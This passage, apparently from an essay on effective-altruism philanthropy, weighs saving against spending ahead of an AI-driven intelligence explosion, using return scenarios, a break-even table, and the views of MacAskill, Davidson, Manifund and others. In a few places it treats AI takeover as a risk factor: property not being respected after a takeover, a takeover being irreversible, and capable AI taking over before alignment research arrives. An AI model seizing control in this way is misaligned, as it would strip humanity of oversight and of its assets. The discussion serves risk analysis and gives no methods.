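The chance of keeping the money has to be conditional on humanity surviving the present hinge, because the 4.75 already includes the risk that it doesn't.

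Suppose that chance is 50%. At a 5% return, money grows about 11.5-fold in 50 years, so the left side is 5.7 and the donor should save. In 20 years, money grows only about 2.7-fold, so the left side is 1.3 and the donor should spend. The table shows how many years apart the hinges must be for saving to be the better choice (own calculations).

| Assumptions | Gap at which saving starts to win |
|---|---|
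| 5% return, 50% chance of keeping the money | 46 years |
| As above, but a 90% chance of keeping it | 34 years |
| As above, but a 10% chance of keeping it | 79 years |
| 7% return, 50% chance | 33 years |
| 5% return, 50% chance, equal risk at both hinges | 14 years |
| 5% return, 50% chance, benefits grow with the square root of the money | 92 years |

The last row is for the case where each additional unit of money does less good than the one before. These diminishing returns can double the necessary wait, since a fund would have to grow a hundredfold to do ten times as much good. A small donor's own spending hardly affects the returns, but they still depend on how much everyone else spends.

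### What fast AI progress does to the sum

Fast progress would bring the later hinges closer. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) list forecasts, ranging from 2027 to 2047, for when AI will be able to do every economically valuable task better than humans. If the later hinges came at about the same time, money saved now would have at most about 21 years to grow, which is a factor of 2.8 at ordinary returns. In the main example, that isn't enough for saving to be better than acting now, even if the fund were certain to survive.

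But returns could be much higher than 5%. Growiec and Prettner argue that once machines can do all the work, the economy could grow almost as fast as the stock of computing power and robots, perhaps 20–30% a year. If investors earned 25%, saving would become the better choice after 10 years instead of 46 (own calculation). In Forethought's July 2026 podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and Tom Davidson suggest that a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously could plausibly expect to multiply their money by 10 to 100. With a 50% chance of keeping the money, a tenfold gain gives an expected multiple of 5, just above the 4.75 needed to justify saving. A hundredfold gain would justify saving even with a 5% chance of keeping the money.

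Growth in output doesn't guarantee such returns. Competition could pass most of the gains to customers, or new companies could replace the ones a donor had invested in. Forethought's figures also hold only if markets haven't yet priced in what AI will do.

A fund is also useful only if others recognise that it owns its assets, and after an AI takeover, they may not. Growiec and Prettner expect a takeover to be irreversible because AI capabilities would keep growing much faster than human ones. A small group of people with an army of loyal machines would also have little need to respect a foundation's property.

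Returns may be highest when property is least secure. Suppose that in a fast transition a fund's money grows a hundredfold but the fund has only a 2% chance of keeping it, while in a slow transition the money doubles and the chance is 90%. If both are equally likely, multiplying the average growth by the average chance gives about 23 times the original sum, which makes saving look excellent. Multiplying growth by chance in each case and then averaging the results gives only 1.9 times, so the donor should spend (own calculation).

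Research may also become cheaper. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect something like a century of technological progress in a decade once AI meaningfully replaces human researchers. If research on reducing the later risk cost a tenth as much, 20 years of saving at 5% would be worth 13 instead of 1.3, and the donor should save. This applies only to research that can wait, because cheaper alignment research would arrive too late if the AI that made it cheaper could already take over.

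### How much to spend before 2030

MacAskill and Davidson think donors shouldn't treat AGI as a deadline for spending their money, and they make a case for spending most of it during the intelligence explosion. Charities struggle to grow quickly now because they can't hire enough good people, and AI workers could remove that limit. Forethought also describes a period when anyone who adapts faster than large institutions can find philanthropic bargains. Donors could direct AIs to research information security, defences against biological weapons, or neglected subjects such as population ethics.

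The two describe this as early-stage research and raise several doubts. New money might crowd out a donor's, and the donor's values might change while they wait. To guard against changing values, they suggest irrevocably handing the money to independent foundations with binding constitutions. MacAskill also worries that learning to give well on a large scale may require years of real-world experience that no amount of AI labour can shorten. They think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

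A draft by MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, according to Manifund's August 2026 reply, *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. Manifund, which runs a grant-making programme, recommends 30–50%.

In the simplest version of Trammell's model, with *c* equal to 1, spending 5% over that period corresponds to a discount rate of about 1.5% a year, while spending 30–50% corresponds to about 10–20% a year (own calculations). MacAskill needn't believe the danger is as low as 1.5% a year, because the model assumes resources are equally influential at all times and he expects much better opportunities during the intelligence explosion.

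Manifund's main argument is that other people's philanthropic money will grow even faster. Many future donors hold shares in AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI that they can't yet sell. Suppose a donor could give $1 billion this year and provide half of all the funding. If the donor waited for that money to grow tenfold, the money those other donors will eventually give would also have grown tenfold, from about $100 billion a year to $1 trillion. The donor's $10 billion would then be 1% of the annual total.

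This is the reverse of Trammell's two-funder model, where impatient donors pay for the early years, so a patient donor does more good by waiting. If most of the money arrives later, even a perfectly patient donor should help make up the shortfall now. *We need unhobbled donors* reaches a similar conclusion for AI safety, on the grounds that the new money will probably arrive slowly and unevenly and miss some neglected projects.

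Manifund also argues that new organisations need time to work out what to do and to earn trust, and that donors learn from seeing which grants succeed. MacAskill partly agrees, and thinks the best use of money now is often whatever lets donors give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. In practice, donors face Mogensen's difficulty in separating spending from investment, because a grant that starts an AI safety organisation does some good today and also gives donors something to fund in 2030.

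The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects more strongly to saving. A commenter on *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* quotes him as saying that by the time savers want to spend, they will be dead, humanity will have lost, or humanity will be winning and funding will be abundant. This is a powerful objection to saving for work on preventing a takeover. It is weaker against saving to influence what happens after humanity survives, because abundant funding might not go to the questions a particular donor cares about. If MacAskill is right that few people will pay for good uses of distant galaxies, a rich and secure world could still have important things to fund.

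A donor who mainly wants to prevent catastrophe has more reason to spend early than one who mainly wants to improve the futures in which humanity survives. Some preparations for surviving disasters also have to start early. One commenter gives the examples of testing crops in simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories, and expects the risks of nuclear war and pandemics to rise as AGI approaches.

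### Saving for centuries and saving for a few years

MacAskill's 2022 and 2026 arguments both favour saving, but they support different plans. In 2022 he argued that the most influential people probably haven't been born yet, which would be a reason to keep a fund closed throughout the AI transition. In 2026 he argued that donors should open the fund during the intelligence explosion, because money will do the most good then. If AI makes the next few decades decisive, a fund that stays closed for 200 years will probably open too late.

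If ordinary risks give a fund a 1% chance each year of losing its money or its purpose, it has about a 13% chance of lasting 200 years. Multiplying that chance by the fund's 17,000-fold growth gives an expected multiple of about 2,300, far more than the 4.75 in the example. But if the fund's share of the world economy is what matters, that share grows only sevenfold, and the expected multiple is about 1 (own calculations). Saving for two centuries could therefore make sense for buying something whose price stays fairly stable, but it would fail the test for funding a contest over who governs. Both results assume that the AI transition leaves decisions open for that long.

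Whether a donor should save for a few years depends on whether their money would grow faster than other people's. If the donor's AI shares grow a hundredfold while everyone else's money stays the same, few uses of the money now would be better than waiting. If the other donors own the same shares, the donor's fraction of the total doesn't grow. In a contest, where the result depends on that fraction, the donor should spend now, however safe the money is.
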